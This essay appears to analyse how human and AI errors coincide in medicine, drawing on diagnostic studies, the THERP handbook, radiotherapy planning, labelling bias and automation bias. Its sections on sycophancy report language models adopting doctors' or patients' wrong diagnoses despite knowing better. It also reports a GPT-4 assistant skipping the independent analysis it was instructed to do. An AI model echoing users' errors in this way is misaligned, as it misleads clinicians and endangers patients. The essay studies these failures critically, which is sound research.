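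They also separated noticing a feature from deciding what it means, and the tool helps only with noticing. Suppose the specialist overlooks 10 per cent of cancers and wrongly dismisses 10 per cent of those she notices, so she misses 19 per cent. A tool that marked every cancer would reduce this only to 10 per cent, because she would still dismiss some of the cancers it marked. In Reason's model, the tool is a slice that covers part of the specialist's task.

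Pairing a person with a less accurate machine can therefore work better. If the doctor in the worked example switched from the program with the 9.5 per cent error rate to one that errs on 15 per cent of both easy and hard cases, the new program would clearly be worse overall. But its errors are unrelated to difficulty, so the covariance is zero and both parties err on 0.095 × 0.15 = 1.4 per cent of cases, about half the previous figure. Strigini and colleagues made the same point about a tool that was especially good at detecting the cancers specialists find hardest. However, the doctor and the new program disagree more often. The program errs on 15 per cent of the cases she gets right, compared with 7.5 per cent for the old one, and each of these is a false conflict in which she may give up a correct answer.

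Covariance is negative if each party does well where the other does badly. Suppose a tenth of the cases are hard only for the doctor, another tenth are hard only for the program, and the rest are easy for both. If the error rates are still 5 per cent on easy cases and 50 per cent on hard ones, each party again errs on 9.5 per cent of cases overall. The two err together on 0.7 per cent of cases, slightly below the 0.9 per cent expected from multiplying their overall error rates.

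The improvement is small because the joint error rate has little room to fall. When each party errs on 9.5 per cent of cases, the joint rate can be anything from 0 to 9.5 per cent, and independent errors would put it at 0.9 per cent. Negative covariance can lower that figure by at most 0.9 points, while positive covariance can raise it by up to 8.6, so assuming independence without checking can underestimate the joint rate by much more than it can overestimate it.

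### Testing independence on the melanoma counts

In the melanoma study described earlier, the physicians diagnosed the lesions without help before they saw the AI's answers, so the study can directly test whether their errors were independent of the AI's. The physicians were wrong in 509 of 1,508 decisions, and the AI was wrong in 296. If the errors were independent, both would have been wrong in about 509 × 296 ÷ 1,508 = 100 decisions. Both were wrong in 150 decisions, which is 50% more.

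In the study by Wies and colleagues, the AI was wrong on 29 per cent of the cases the physicians got wrong and 15 per cent of the cases they got right, which suggests that the two sets of errors were not statistically independent. Wies and colleagues inferred independence because the physicians answered first. That order rules out copying, so the first part of the covariance should be close to zero, but it does not make the errors independent.

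The 1,508 decisions are not independent, because many physicians read the same lesions and the AI gave each lesion a single answer. A few misleading moles could therefore account for much of the excess of 50. That excess would be about seven standard deviations if the decisions were independent, but as a rough check, it would be about two if every ten decisions carried only as much information as one, which is only suggestive. Wies and colleagues have made the data public, so somebody could repeat the test lesion by lesion.

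The subgroup results are consistent with the idea that physicians and the AI find the same lesions difficult. Among the 20 weakest physicians, the physician and the AI were both wrong in 41 decisions, compared with about 35 expected under independence. Among the 15 best, both were wrong in 13 decisions, compared with 5 expected. Weak physicians presumably make many mistakes on ordinary lesions, which the AI gets right. Good physicians make few of those mistakes, so the few they do make are mostly on lesions that are hard for everyone, including the AI. Because 13 is a small number, this pattern needs support from other data.

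Showing the physicians the AI's answers strengthened the dependence. Working alone, they were wrong in 30 per cent of the decisions where the AI was right and 51 per cent of those where it was wrong. After seeing its answers, they were wrong in 18 per cent and 66 per cent. Strigini and colleagues proposed analysing human-machine systems with this second pair of figures, because the person makes the final decision and the system fails whenever that decision is wrong. Here the overall error rate is 0.80 × 18 + 0.20 × 66, or about 28 per cent. This is lower than the physicians' unaided 34 per cent, but it depends far more on whether the AI is right.

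Tests of this kind need many cases because joint errors are rare. Amoei and colleagues give an invented example of a hospital that compares its clinicians with a language model on 1,000 cases. Only the clinicians are wrong in 8 per cent of cases, only the model in 6 per cent, and both in 1.5 per cent. The overall error rates are 9.5 per cent for the clinicians and 7.5 per cent for the model. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 per cent of cases. The observed rate is about twice that, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 2.5 per cent.

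Showing that errors are not associated is even harder. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if the joint error rate exceeds 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors, and might call the result inconclusive if the confidence interval includes that limit. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass only 3 per cent of 1,000-case audits and 60 per cent of 20,000-case audits. Few hospitals could establish the correct diagnosis for 20,000 patients just to approve one model. Amoei and colleagues know of no site that has published such a comparison between its own unaided clinicians and the language model it planned to use.

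### Dependence in the nuclear industry's handbook

Safety analysts often have to estimate joint failures without such data. In 1983, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) in a handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, NUREG/CR-1278. An analyst using THERP judges how closely two tasks are linked, for example by time, place or the people involved, and chooses one of five levels of dependence. Each level has a formula for the chance that the second task fails once the first has failed, based on *N*, the second task's failure rate when it stands alone.

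| Level of dependence | Chance that the second fails after the first | Value if *N* = 0.095 | Joint rate if the first also fails 9.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.095 | 0.9% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) ÷ 20 | 0.140 | 1.3% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) ÷ 7 | 0.224 | 2.1% |
| High | (1 + *N*) ÷ 2 | 0.548 | 5.2% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 9.5% |

Under the high-dependence formula, the second layer is certain to fail in half of the cases where the first layer fails, and has its usual chance *N* of failing in the other half. The share of cases where the second layer is certain to fail drops to one in seven under moderate dependence and one in twenty under low dependence. The handbook deals with human tasks, so applying it to a doctor and a program is an extension, but the arithmetic is the same. The easy-and-hard example, with its joint rate of 2.7 per cent, falls between moderate and high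 dependence, and the melanoma counts fall between low and moderate.

Shared difficulty and THERP's high dependence are different things. When two parties work separately, the rate at which both fail on the same case cannot exceed the better one's error rate. Suppose a program working alone errs on 1 per cent of cases and a doctor errs on 9.5 per cent. The program cannot err on half of the doctor's mistakes, because those would be nearly 5 per cent of all cases. THERP's formula for high dependence gives that result, which is possible only if the second party sees the first one's answer and tends to follow it.

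THERP's dependence levels also start at zero, so an analyst cannot use them to account for negative covariance. In a safety case, it is probably better to overestimate the chance of joint failure this way than to underestimate it.

### Do people and machines make different mistakes?

Doctors and language models err for different reasons, but they can still fail on the same patients. Amoei and colleagues cite a survey of 6,695 physicians in which burnout and fatigue were associated with self-reported major errors. Language models invent references, their accuracy changes with the order of the clinical facts, and they may answer the same question differently on a second run. But the same ambiguous symptoms may mislead both, a doctor because they resemble a case she saw last week, and a model because similar descriptions in its training text mostly concerned another disease. Models also learn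 from text that people wrote, so they may pick up the habits of thought that mislead doctors. Amoei and colleagues note that in mammography, lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

Rare diseases are likely to be hard for both AI and doctors. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that clinical AI performs reliably only on common presentations, because rare ones hardly appear in its training data. Most doctors have also seen few rare cases. However, some cases that are hard for a machine would be easy for a specialist. Toma and Yusupov describe programs that look for fractures on X-rays and fail badly on children's wrists, whose bones contain growth plates that a children's radiologist sees every day.

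*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison. It used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals practise diagnosis, and 40,762 answers from physicians. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed the five most probable diagnoses for the same cases. Physicians could enter one diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers then combined the answers, giving more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and to more accurate sources.

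A physician and a model together did better than either alone. Adding even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally improved the result slightly. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician, partly because these models were more accurate than the average physician, but also because models and physicians made different errors. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from the model's list in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, and an individual physician then supplied it 30 to 38 per cent of the time. Physicians missed it in 49 per cent of cases, and the models then supplied it 31 to 51 per cent of the time.

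Zöller and colleagues call these errors complementary, which is true for the purpose of combining answers, but the errors are not independent. The best model missed 34 per cent of the diagnoses, and if physicians got 30 per cent of those right, both missed about 24 per cent. Starting with the physicians gives the same figure, since they missed 49 per cent and the model missed 49 per cent of those. If the errors were independent, both would have missed about 17 per cent (0.34 × 0.49). For the weakest model, both missed about 34 per cent, compared with 26 per cent under independence. These calculations assume that the ends of the published ranges belong to the same models, and the close match between the two calculations for the best model suggests that they do.

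The researchers also pooled physicians' answers in groups of five. The groups missed only 22 per cent of the diagnoses, but the models supplied only 17 to 32 per cent of the diagnoses the groups missed. The best model and a group both missed about 15 per cent of all diagnoses, twice the 7.5 per cent expected if their errors were independent. For the best model and a single physician, the rate of shared misses was 1.4 times the expected rate. The groups made fewer errors than single physicians, but a larger share of those errors coincided with the model's, as with the best physicians in the melanoma study. A hospital that already has good doctors or asks for second opinions should therefore expect a program to catch a smaller share of its remaining mistakes than it would at other hospitals.

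The five models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, and later models would probably miss fewer of these diagnoses. The joint error rate would then fall, but most of the models' remaining misses might be on cases that physicians also miss.

Even when both parties were wrong, they did not necessarily make the same mistake. The medical vocabulary that Zöller and colleagues used to match answers contains more than 83,000 disorders, so there are many possible wrong answers. Pairs of models gave the same top diagnosis more often than physician-model pairs did, and the gap was particularly wide when both answers were wrong. This is good evidence that a model makes a better check on a physician than on another model. Many of the joint misses would have shown up as disagreements rather than false confirmations.

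The practice cases may not resemble ordinary medical work. Editors chose them partly for their teaching value, so they probably left out many routine cases and perhaps some of the hardest. Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they found as an upper limit for clinical practice. The physicians could also stop after one diagnosis while the models had to give five, so a "miss" means something slightly different for each. But the physicians answered without the models' help, and the models saw only the case descriptions, so the extra joint misses must come from the cases themselves or from what the models had learned from medical writing.

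## How a person's mistake gets into the machine's answer

Programs often rely on information from people, so a human mistake can cause a machine's error. A person may type in the numbers a program uses in its calculations, or tell a chatbot what she suspects before asking for its opinion. People also labelled the images from which many programs learned. A doctor and a program that work independently may also err on the same patients, because some patients are hard for both. But when the human mistake causes the machine's error, the two may coincide even on easy cases.

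### A correct calculation from a wrong entry

To treat prostate cancer with radiation, a clinic aims at the prostate plus a margin of a few millimetres, because the organ moves and the patient never lies in the same position twice. If the margin is too thin, the beam may miss part of the prostate on some days. Planning software can now outline the organs on a CT scan and work out the beams by itself, but a person still has to enter the dose and the margin.

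Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, tested whether medical physicists would notice errors in those entries. They used a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant, a program meant for clinics in low- and middle-income countries, to make plans for 20 patients, ten of them typical cases and ten deliberately difficult. The written instructions called for a dose of 60 gray to the prostate, with a margin of 4 mm at the back and 6 mm in every other direction. The researchers entered different values in five of the plans. Two had a dose of 66 gray and four had a margin of only 3 mm, so one plan contained both errors.

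Five physicists, whose experience ranged from three months to ten years, reviewed all 20 plans. They had the written instructions but not the form that showed what the user had entered. In the first ten plans, the names of the target areas gave the dose but not the margin. In the other ten, each name also ended in "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin". The physicists then reviewed the first ten again with an extra outline drawn 5 mm around each organ for comparison.

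They did fairly well on the dose. Four of the five found the wrong dose in the first ten plans, three found the one in the second ten, and nobody objected to a correct dose. That is seven detections out of ten, but Court and colleagues report 80 per cent. The difference may arise because the paper's text has two wrong doses in the second group, while its list of plans has one.

The physicists checked the margins poorly. Two never commented on them and missed all four errors. The other three caught all four but also objected to many of the 16 plans with correct margins. Their published specificities (the share of correct plans that a reviewer leaves alone) were 63, 31 and 13 per cent, which correspond to 6, 11 and 14 false alarms. The last of these physicists objected to the margins in 18 of the 20 plans, so catching the four wrong ones is little evidence of an ability to detect errors. In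 a clinic where one plan in a hundred had a wrong margin, even the best of the three would raise about 37 false alarms for each real error, and colleagues would soon start ignoring the objections.

Neither the labels nor the extra outline helped. The dose was probably easier to check because it appears in the plan as a number. A margin is a distance in three dimensions, and the physicists had to measure it on the screen or redraw it in their own planning system. That system computes margins slightly differently from the program that made the plan.

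The finished plans with wrong margins also met the required dose objectives, because the software measured the dose against the target it had been given. A physicist who checked only those objectives would have missed the error. When Court and colleagues measured the dose against the correct target, the dose reaching at least 98 per cent of the prostate target fell from a median of 59.0 gray to 56.2, below the required 57. For the lymph nodes it fell from 44.9 to 41.8, below the required 44.65.

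Five reviewers from one hospital and four wrong margins are too few to establish a detection rate. Court and colleagues also made the task harder by withholding the entry form, which they did because they believe reviewers often don't read such documents. They argue that a larger study would be unlikely to change the conclusion. That seems fair for the claim that a clinic can't rely on this review, but the study did not test the other people who check a plan, including the oncologist and the therapists.

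The software outlines organs and calculates beams independently, so a physicist can compare that work with her own judgement. But it is barely a layer of defence against a wrong margin, because its only check is a limit on the values users may enter, and 3 mm was within the limit. It carries any mistake within the limit into a plan that has neat outlines and meets its objectives, much as a dosing program carries forward a wrong body weight. At least one serious hospital overdose also began with a wrong entry. To notice the problem, a reviewer would have to see the entered value next to the intended one and be looking for a discrepancy. The label "NonStandardMargin" appeared on the screen but made no difference. Court and colleagues are now adding a warning at the moment of entry, when the user still remembers what she meant to type.

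### Telling the machine what one suspects

Unlike a radiotherapy program, which has no independent estimate of the right margin, a language model can produce its own diagnosis, so it could in principle contradict the doctor who consults it. But its answer depends on everything in the question, including any diagnosis the doctor mentions. Researchers call the tendency to repeat a user's view sycophancy. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* defines it narrowly as output that affirms users' beliefs whether or not they are correct, so the term need not imply a wish to flatter.

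In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) measured the effect on diagnoses of the jaw and mouth. They wrote 200 cases in Turkish, half with an image and half with text only, and gave each to five models in three versions. The neutral version asked for the most likely diagnosis. The second added that the finding "is thought to be associated with" a particular wrong diagnosis. In the third, an oral and maxillofacial radiologist had supposedly said that the finding was consistent with that diagnosis. Two specialists had checked that every wrong diagnosis was plausible. The researchers asked each question in a new session, so no model could refer to its earlier answer.

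| Model | Correct, neutral question | Correct, unattributed suggestion | Correct, specialist's suggestion | Adopted the specialist's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 57.5% | 43.5% | 28.5% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 65.0% | 53.0% | 32.5% | 54.0% |
| Grok 4 | 58.5% | 50.5% | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.5% | 39.0% | 33.0% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.5% | 53.0% | 44.0% | 34.5% |
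| Average | 58.8% | 47.8% | 35.5% | 43.0% |

If a dentist who has settled on one of these wrong diagnoses asks a neutral question, the model gives the right answer 59 per cent of the time, which gives her a chance to correct herself. If she mentions that a specialist shares her view, the model gives the right answer only 36 per cent of the time and repeats her mistake 43 per cent of the time. Gemini scored highest on the neutral questions, but its accuracy fell the most, so ranking the models by accuracy would not have identified the safest one to consult.

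Accuracy understates the damage, because a suggestion can also change one wrong answer into another. In an example from Geduk and colleagues, a specialist suggests central giant cell granuloma for a patient who has an ameloblastoma, a tumour of the jaw. Asked neutrally, a model answers "odontogenic myxoma", which is also wrong but disagrees with the specialist. When the question includes the specialist's opinion, the model answers "central giant cell granuloma" and falsely confirms it. With the opinion included, the models gave the specialist's diagnosis in 37 to 66 per cent of the cases they had got wrong unaided. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* reports the same effect in simulated consultations with six older models. When the patient offered a wrong self-diagnosis, between 47 and 81 per cent of a model's errors matched it, compared with the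 third expected by chance.

The models' stated confidence averaged 90 per cent on neutral questions and 77 per cent on questions that included a specialist's opinion, but their accuracy fell much more. When the opinion was included, the models were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so their stated confidence was little help in spotting errors.

In this experiment the specialist's suggestion was always wrong, so any weight that a model gave it counted as a failure. In ordinary use specialists are usually right, and following them might well make a model more accurate. But a program that always repeated the diagnosis of a doctor who is right 80 per cent of the time would be more accurate than every model in the table, and it would never catch one of her mistakes.

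Ignorance does not fully explain the behaviour either. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested models with requests to explain why a drug was safer than the same drug under its brand name, such as why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. The models could match such names almost perfectly, yet GPT-4 and two of its variants complied with all 50 requests. With a reminder to recall the facts and permission to refuse, GPT-4 rejected 94 per cent of the requests and gave the right reason. These models are old, but the result shows that a model can contain the fact that would expose a user's error and still produce text that builds on the error.

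### How often it happens

Estimates of sycophancy vary widely. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials on five models that hospitals could install on their own computers. The models endorsed a false claim in 2.5 per cent of trials when it was part of the first question, and in 7.0 per cent when the user raised it to challenge a correct answer. In such challenges, the odds that a model would endorse the claim were 2.6 times as high if the user claimed to be a physician instead of a layperson, which is a problem if the model is meant to check physicians' work.

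*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) found higher rates with simulated patients who insisted on a diagnosis for three turns without adding new symptoms. Averaged over nine models, the patient's wrong belief became the leading diagnosis in 23 per cent of conversations, and in 32 per cent when it was close to the truth. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, did better, adopting these close beliefs in 11 and 16 per cent of conversations, but both still lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on examination questions. Part of the reason is that a model may drop a correct diagnosis without adopting the patient's. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 42 per cent of these conversations, mostly to a third disease.

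The type of question probably explains much of the difference between studies. Ping and colleagues used factual questions with answers from US government health websites, while Geduk and colleagues used diagnostic puzzles that the models often failed even without a misleading hint. Manoranjan and colleagues found that every model gave up its less confident diagnoses more readily. If this holds generally, a doctor's suggestion has most influence on difficult cases, where she is also most likely to be wrong. The two diagnostic studies also switched off the models' reasoning modes, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Reasoning may help, but in the trials by Ping and colleagues, a reasoning model had the highest rate when users challenged its answers.

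Most of these experiments used scripted users, but *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 physicians working with a customised version of GPT-4. In one arm of the trial, the physicians wrote down their own diagnoses and pasted them into the program with the case. The program had instructions to complete an independent analysis before considering the physician's answers. The researchers noticed from the transcripts that it wasn't doing this, so they compared 29 cases from this arm with 29 in which the model had seen only the case. The model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second. The sample is small, the researchers thought of the comparison only afterwards, and many of the shared diagnoses may have been correct. Still, a gap of that size is hard to explain if the analysis was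 independent.

A language model is therefore a separate layer only to the extent that its answer would have been the same if the doctor had not mentioned her guess. She cannot tell this from an ordinary reply. To find out, she would need to ask a neutral version of the question in a session where she had not mentioned the guess.

### How a guess comes back as reassurance

Geduk and colleagues point out that the influence can be circular. For example, a clinician suspects a granuloma and says so in her question. The model's answer gives granuloma as the most likely diagnosis and lists findings that fit it. She reads this as a second opinion, becomes more certain, and asks a follow-up question that assumes the diagnosis is right. Each step feels like progress, but she has no new evidence about the patient.

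Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed that even a perfectly logical person can fall into this trap. Suppose she gives each possible explanation *h* a probability p(*h*), and tells a chatbot which one she favours, *h*\*. The chatbot replies with some observation *d*. She revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule:

p(*h* | *d*) ∝ p(*d* | *h*) × p(*h*)

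This is right if the observation comes from the real world. If the chatbot instead generates an observation that fits *h*\*, she is counting her own guess as evidence. Batista and Griffiths proved that, averaged over many people and replies, the exchange leaves the probabilities unchanged. But each person tends to become surer of the explanation she named.

In a simple example, a hundred doctors see the same patient, and each gives disease A a 60 per cent chance and disease B a 40 per cent chance. Sixty tell the chatbot that they suspect A, and forty say B. Four times out of five, the chatbot's observation points to whichever disease the doctor named, but the doctors assume that it points to the true disease that often. On average, doctors who named A go from 60 to 74 per cent sure of A, and those who named B go from 40 to 61 per cent sure of B. The average belief in A across all hundred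 is still 60 per cent, so the group has learned nothing, but its members now disagree more, and more confidently.

Batista and Griffiths then gave 557 people a number puzzle. Participants had to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers were even, and over three rounds a chatbot showed them further examples. When the examples came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5 per cent found the rule. With an unmodified chatbot, 5.9 per cent did, and their confidence rose about as much as that of people whose chatbot had instructions to confirm their guesses. More people dropped out of the random group, which may have raised its success rate, but probably not by enough to explain a fivefold difference.

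People treat a machine's agreement as a reason to stop checking. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis, participants chose a diagnosis and then received an AI's recommendation. They changed their choice in 45.7 per cent of trials when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2 per cent when it agreed. On a seven-point scale, the change in their confidence was about one point more positive after agreement than after contradiction.

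These experiments cover the two halves of the circle separately, and none followed clinicians through both. The trial by Everett and colleagues suggests that a model that often echoes a physician can still add something she missed. Physicians who showed GPT-4 their own diagnoses first improved their average score from 75 to 82 per cent. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The trial did not report how often GPT-4's agreement left a wrong diagnosis in place.

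### Habits learned from labels

Programs that read medical images usually learn from examples that people have labelled. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, warns that these labels are often subjective readings, not established facts. Experts disagree with one another, and the same expert may label an image differently when tired. What a program learns from their errors depends on how those errors are distributed.

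Suppose radiologists label 20 per cent of tumours as harmless. If these errors fall at random, four out of five tumours of every kind still carry the right label. A program that learns the usual label for each appearance will call them all tumours, and so become more accurate than the radiologists, although according to the review a network may eventually memorise random errors. Now suppose the same number of errors all fall on flat tumours, which are a quarter of the total. Four out of five flat tumours then carry the label "harmless", and the program learns to repeat the radiologists' mistake. If the developers test it on other images that the same radiologists labelled, it will appear to classify 80 per cent of the flat tumours correctly, when in fact it misses every one.

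The argument is sound, but direct evidence that medical programs have inherited particular human errors is thin. Researchers can more easily show that the labels contain errors. *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* examined 736,083 photographs from a national screening programme for diabetic eye disease. Ophthalmologists who did not know the earlier results re-examined a random sample of the images on which a program and the human graders disagreed, and they found errors in the graders' labels. This design would miss an inherited error, because the program and the graders would agree on the affected images and the ophthalmologists would never see them. To demonstrate inheritance, researchers would need to re-examine cases on which the program and the labels agree, using evidence that does not depend on the same kind of reading, such as a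 biopsy.

There is better evidence that training can pass on a human preference. Developers often train language models by rewarding the answers that human raters like. Everett and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, suggest that raters like agreement and flattery, so the training favours models that agree and flatter. On this account, a model tends to repeat a doctor's guess partly because raters preferred agreement during its training.

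An image program that has learned a common human error is still a separate layer against a doctor's slips, such as overlooking a lesion because she is tired, but not against mistakes she shares with the people who labelled the images. This is true even if she decides before seeing the program's answer. Nothing about the individual patient would alert her to a shared mistake. She would need to know who supplied the labels and whether anyone had checked them against tissue samples. *Artificial intelligence in thyroid ultrasound*, another review, recommends that check and criticises many studies for not reporting how well their labellers agreed. Even high agreement would not show that the labels were correct, because labellers who trained in the same way may all misread the same tumour.

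## How a machine's presence and agreement change human checking

A person's mistake can get into a machine's answer, and a machine can also change how carefully a person checks. Suppose a nurse knows that the infusion pump has an alarm for high rates. The machine's presence alone may weaken his check, so that he glances at the display instead of reading it, before the pump has given any sign of whether the rate is right. If he does read the display properly and wonders whether the rate is too high, the alarm's silence may seem like agreement and lead him to drop the question.

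The two effects call for different experiments. To measure the effect of presence, researchers must compare people who have the machine with people who don't. To measure the effect of agreement, they must first get everyone's answer, then tell some people that the machine agrees, ask the others only to look again, and compare the two groups. Several well-known experiments lack one or both of these comparisons.

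### Omission, commission and complacency

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues used the term "automation bias" in 1998 for errors they saw among pilots in a simulated flight. Skitka's group later divided these errors into two kinds. A person makes an error of commission by following a machine's wrong advice despite better evidence against it, as when a doctor replaces a correct dose with a program's wrong one. An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine gave no warning, even though other signs showed a problem. For example, a nurse might overlook a patient's falling blood pressure because the monitor is silent.

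Skitka's group gave students monitoring tasks modelled on flying. The researchers told them that the automated aid could fail and that the other instruments were always right, yet many students followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it. Alberdi and colleagues report in their review that students with an occasionally wrong aid were more likely to make errors than students who did the same task without any aid.

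People often explain such results by complacency, a contented state in which a person doesn't examine the evidence closely enough. Automation bias is a pattern in people's decisions, while complacency is a guess about the state of mind behind it. Researchers disagree about how to define and measure complacency. Neville Moray objected that calling operators complacent blames them for what are often faults in the machine. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon argued that operators who know a tool is unreliable may still depend on it because they want to save their attention for other work.

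Alberdi and colleagues studied a tool that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. They found signs of automation bias among readers who said they mistrusted the tool, which gave them reason to doubt that complacency explains the bias. They describe three ways in which a reader can miss a cancer because the tool failed to mark it. She may search the rest of the film less thoroughly. She may have decided to recall the woman for further tests and then change her mind when she sees no mark, although the designers never meant a missing mark to be evidence of health. Or she may become less cautious about borderline features and leave a faint shadow alone unless the tool marks it.

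A tool can weaken human checking even when people have little trust in it. A sensitive cancer-detection tool produces many false marks, and the people reading the images spend time working out why each one is there, which leaves less time to search. They may dismiss a true mark along with a cluster of obviously false ones around it, so the tool can contribute to a miss even when it has found the cancer. Some people also make less effort simply because they are not working alone, which psychologists call social loafing when the partner is another person. Telling hospital staff to trust the tool less would therefore probably change little.

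### How a defence can weaken the others

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate tasks because they think people are unreliable, but leave people with whatever they could not work out how to automate. This usually includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are poor at watching for rare events, and even a motivated person struggles to do it for more than about half an hour. Operators also lose the skill needed to take over, because the machine now does the work that used to keep them in practice. Improving the machine makes both problems worse, because failures become rarer and operators get less practice.

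Medicine provides some evidence of this loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland, who look for bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the centres introduced an AI that points out such growths, the doctors found at least one in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without the AI. The researchers did not assign examinations at random, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the fall.

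Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described a "fallacy of defence in depth". A fault in a simple system soon has a visible effect and somebody repairs it, but in a system with several layers of defence, the other layers compensate for the faulty one, so work continues as usual and nobody notices the fault. As long as nurses enter the right rates, for example, nobody will notice that the pump's limit is too high to be useful. Holes can then accumulate in several layers while the safety record stays excellent, and managers may take that record as proof that the defences work.

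Reason took up both ideas in his 1997 book, which has a chapter on "dangerous defences", safeguards that conceal faults or cause accidents themselves. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of a safety measure, an emergency power arrangement. The usual drawing of the Swiss cheese model does not show such effects, but an extra slice helps only if it catches more than it causes the other slices to miss.

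### What happens when the suggestion is wrong

In a 2023 experiment on automation bias, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

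| Experience of the radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez, who reports these figures, warns that a system that errs on 12 cases in 40 is far worse than those in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The table also has no results for mammograms read without a suggestion. Some of the radiologists would have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms on their own, and a few of those errors would have matched the suggestion.

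A smaller study of errors of omission, reviewed by Sánchez, did include unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without an AI's marks while a device tracked their eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it. The readers saw the same films both times, so the missing marks apparently made them less likely to find a cancer that most of them could find alone. The study had too few readers to give a precise figure, and its films were chosen to contain many AI errors, but the drop is what one would expect if people search less when a machine is searching too.

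Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten patients' vital signs and laboratory results and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Depending on the condition, participants had no AI help, a predicted chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, notes that pointed out relevant data, or both. Accurate predictions improved performance by 50 to 60 per cent, while the most inaccurate ones reduced it by more than 100 per cent.

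The university does not explain the scale on which performance fell by more than 100 per cent. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. If the percentages refer to the gap between those two ratings, a fall of more than 100 per cent would mean that participants worried more about stable patients than about those in danger.

Some of the notes pointed to data that did not support the prediction, so participants had evidence on the screen that it was wrong, but the notes made very little difference. Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, said that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overrode everything else. This resembles the result with Skitka's students, who could also see good evidence against the machine. But nearly all the participants in this experiment were students, and most were undergraduates with varying amounts of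 clinical training, so experienced nurses might have made more use of the notes.

### A copilot with its suggestions hidden

To find out how many matching errors the machine causes, researchers need to know how often a person and a machine would make the same error without any contact. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) offers a way to measure this. Thirteen family doctors from Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model, and the cases were deliberately difficult. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and made its own diagnoses. The doctor saw its suggestions on screen in 140 randomly chosen consultations, while in the other 120 they stayed hidden.

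The assistant's leading suggestions were wrong in 51 of the consultations where the doctor could see them. The doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of these (56.9 per cent). In the 47 consultations where a wrong suggestion stayed hidden, the doctor's first diagnosis still matched it in 19 (40.4 per cent). Those doctors could not have copied the assistant. Doctor and assistant had made the same mistake about the same patient, as happens when a case is misleading for both. The 56.9 per cent therefore overstates how often doctors copied the assistant's mistakes.

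If coincidence alone produces a match rate of 40 per cent, then visible suggestions added about 17 percentage points, and less than a third of the 29 matches would be due to the display. After adjusting for differences between doctors and cases, Cusacovich and colleagues estimated the difference at 17.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to +36.8. The result was not statistically significant (*P* = .09) and is compatible with both no effect and a large one. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 140 wrong suggestions in each arm, roughly three times as many as this one had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size.

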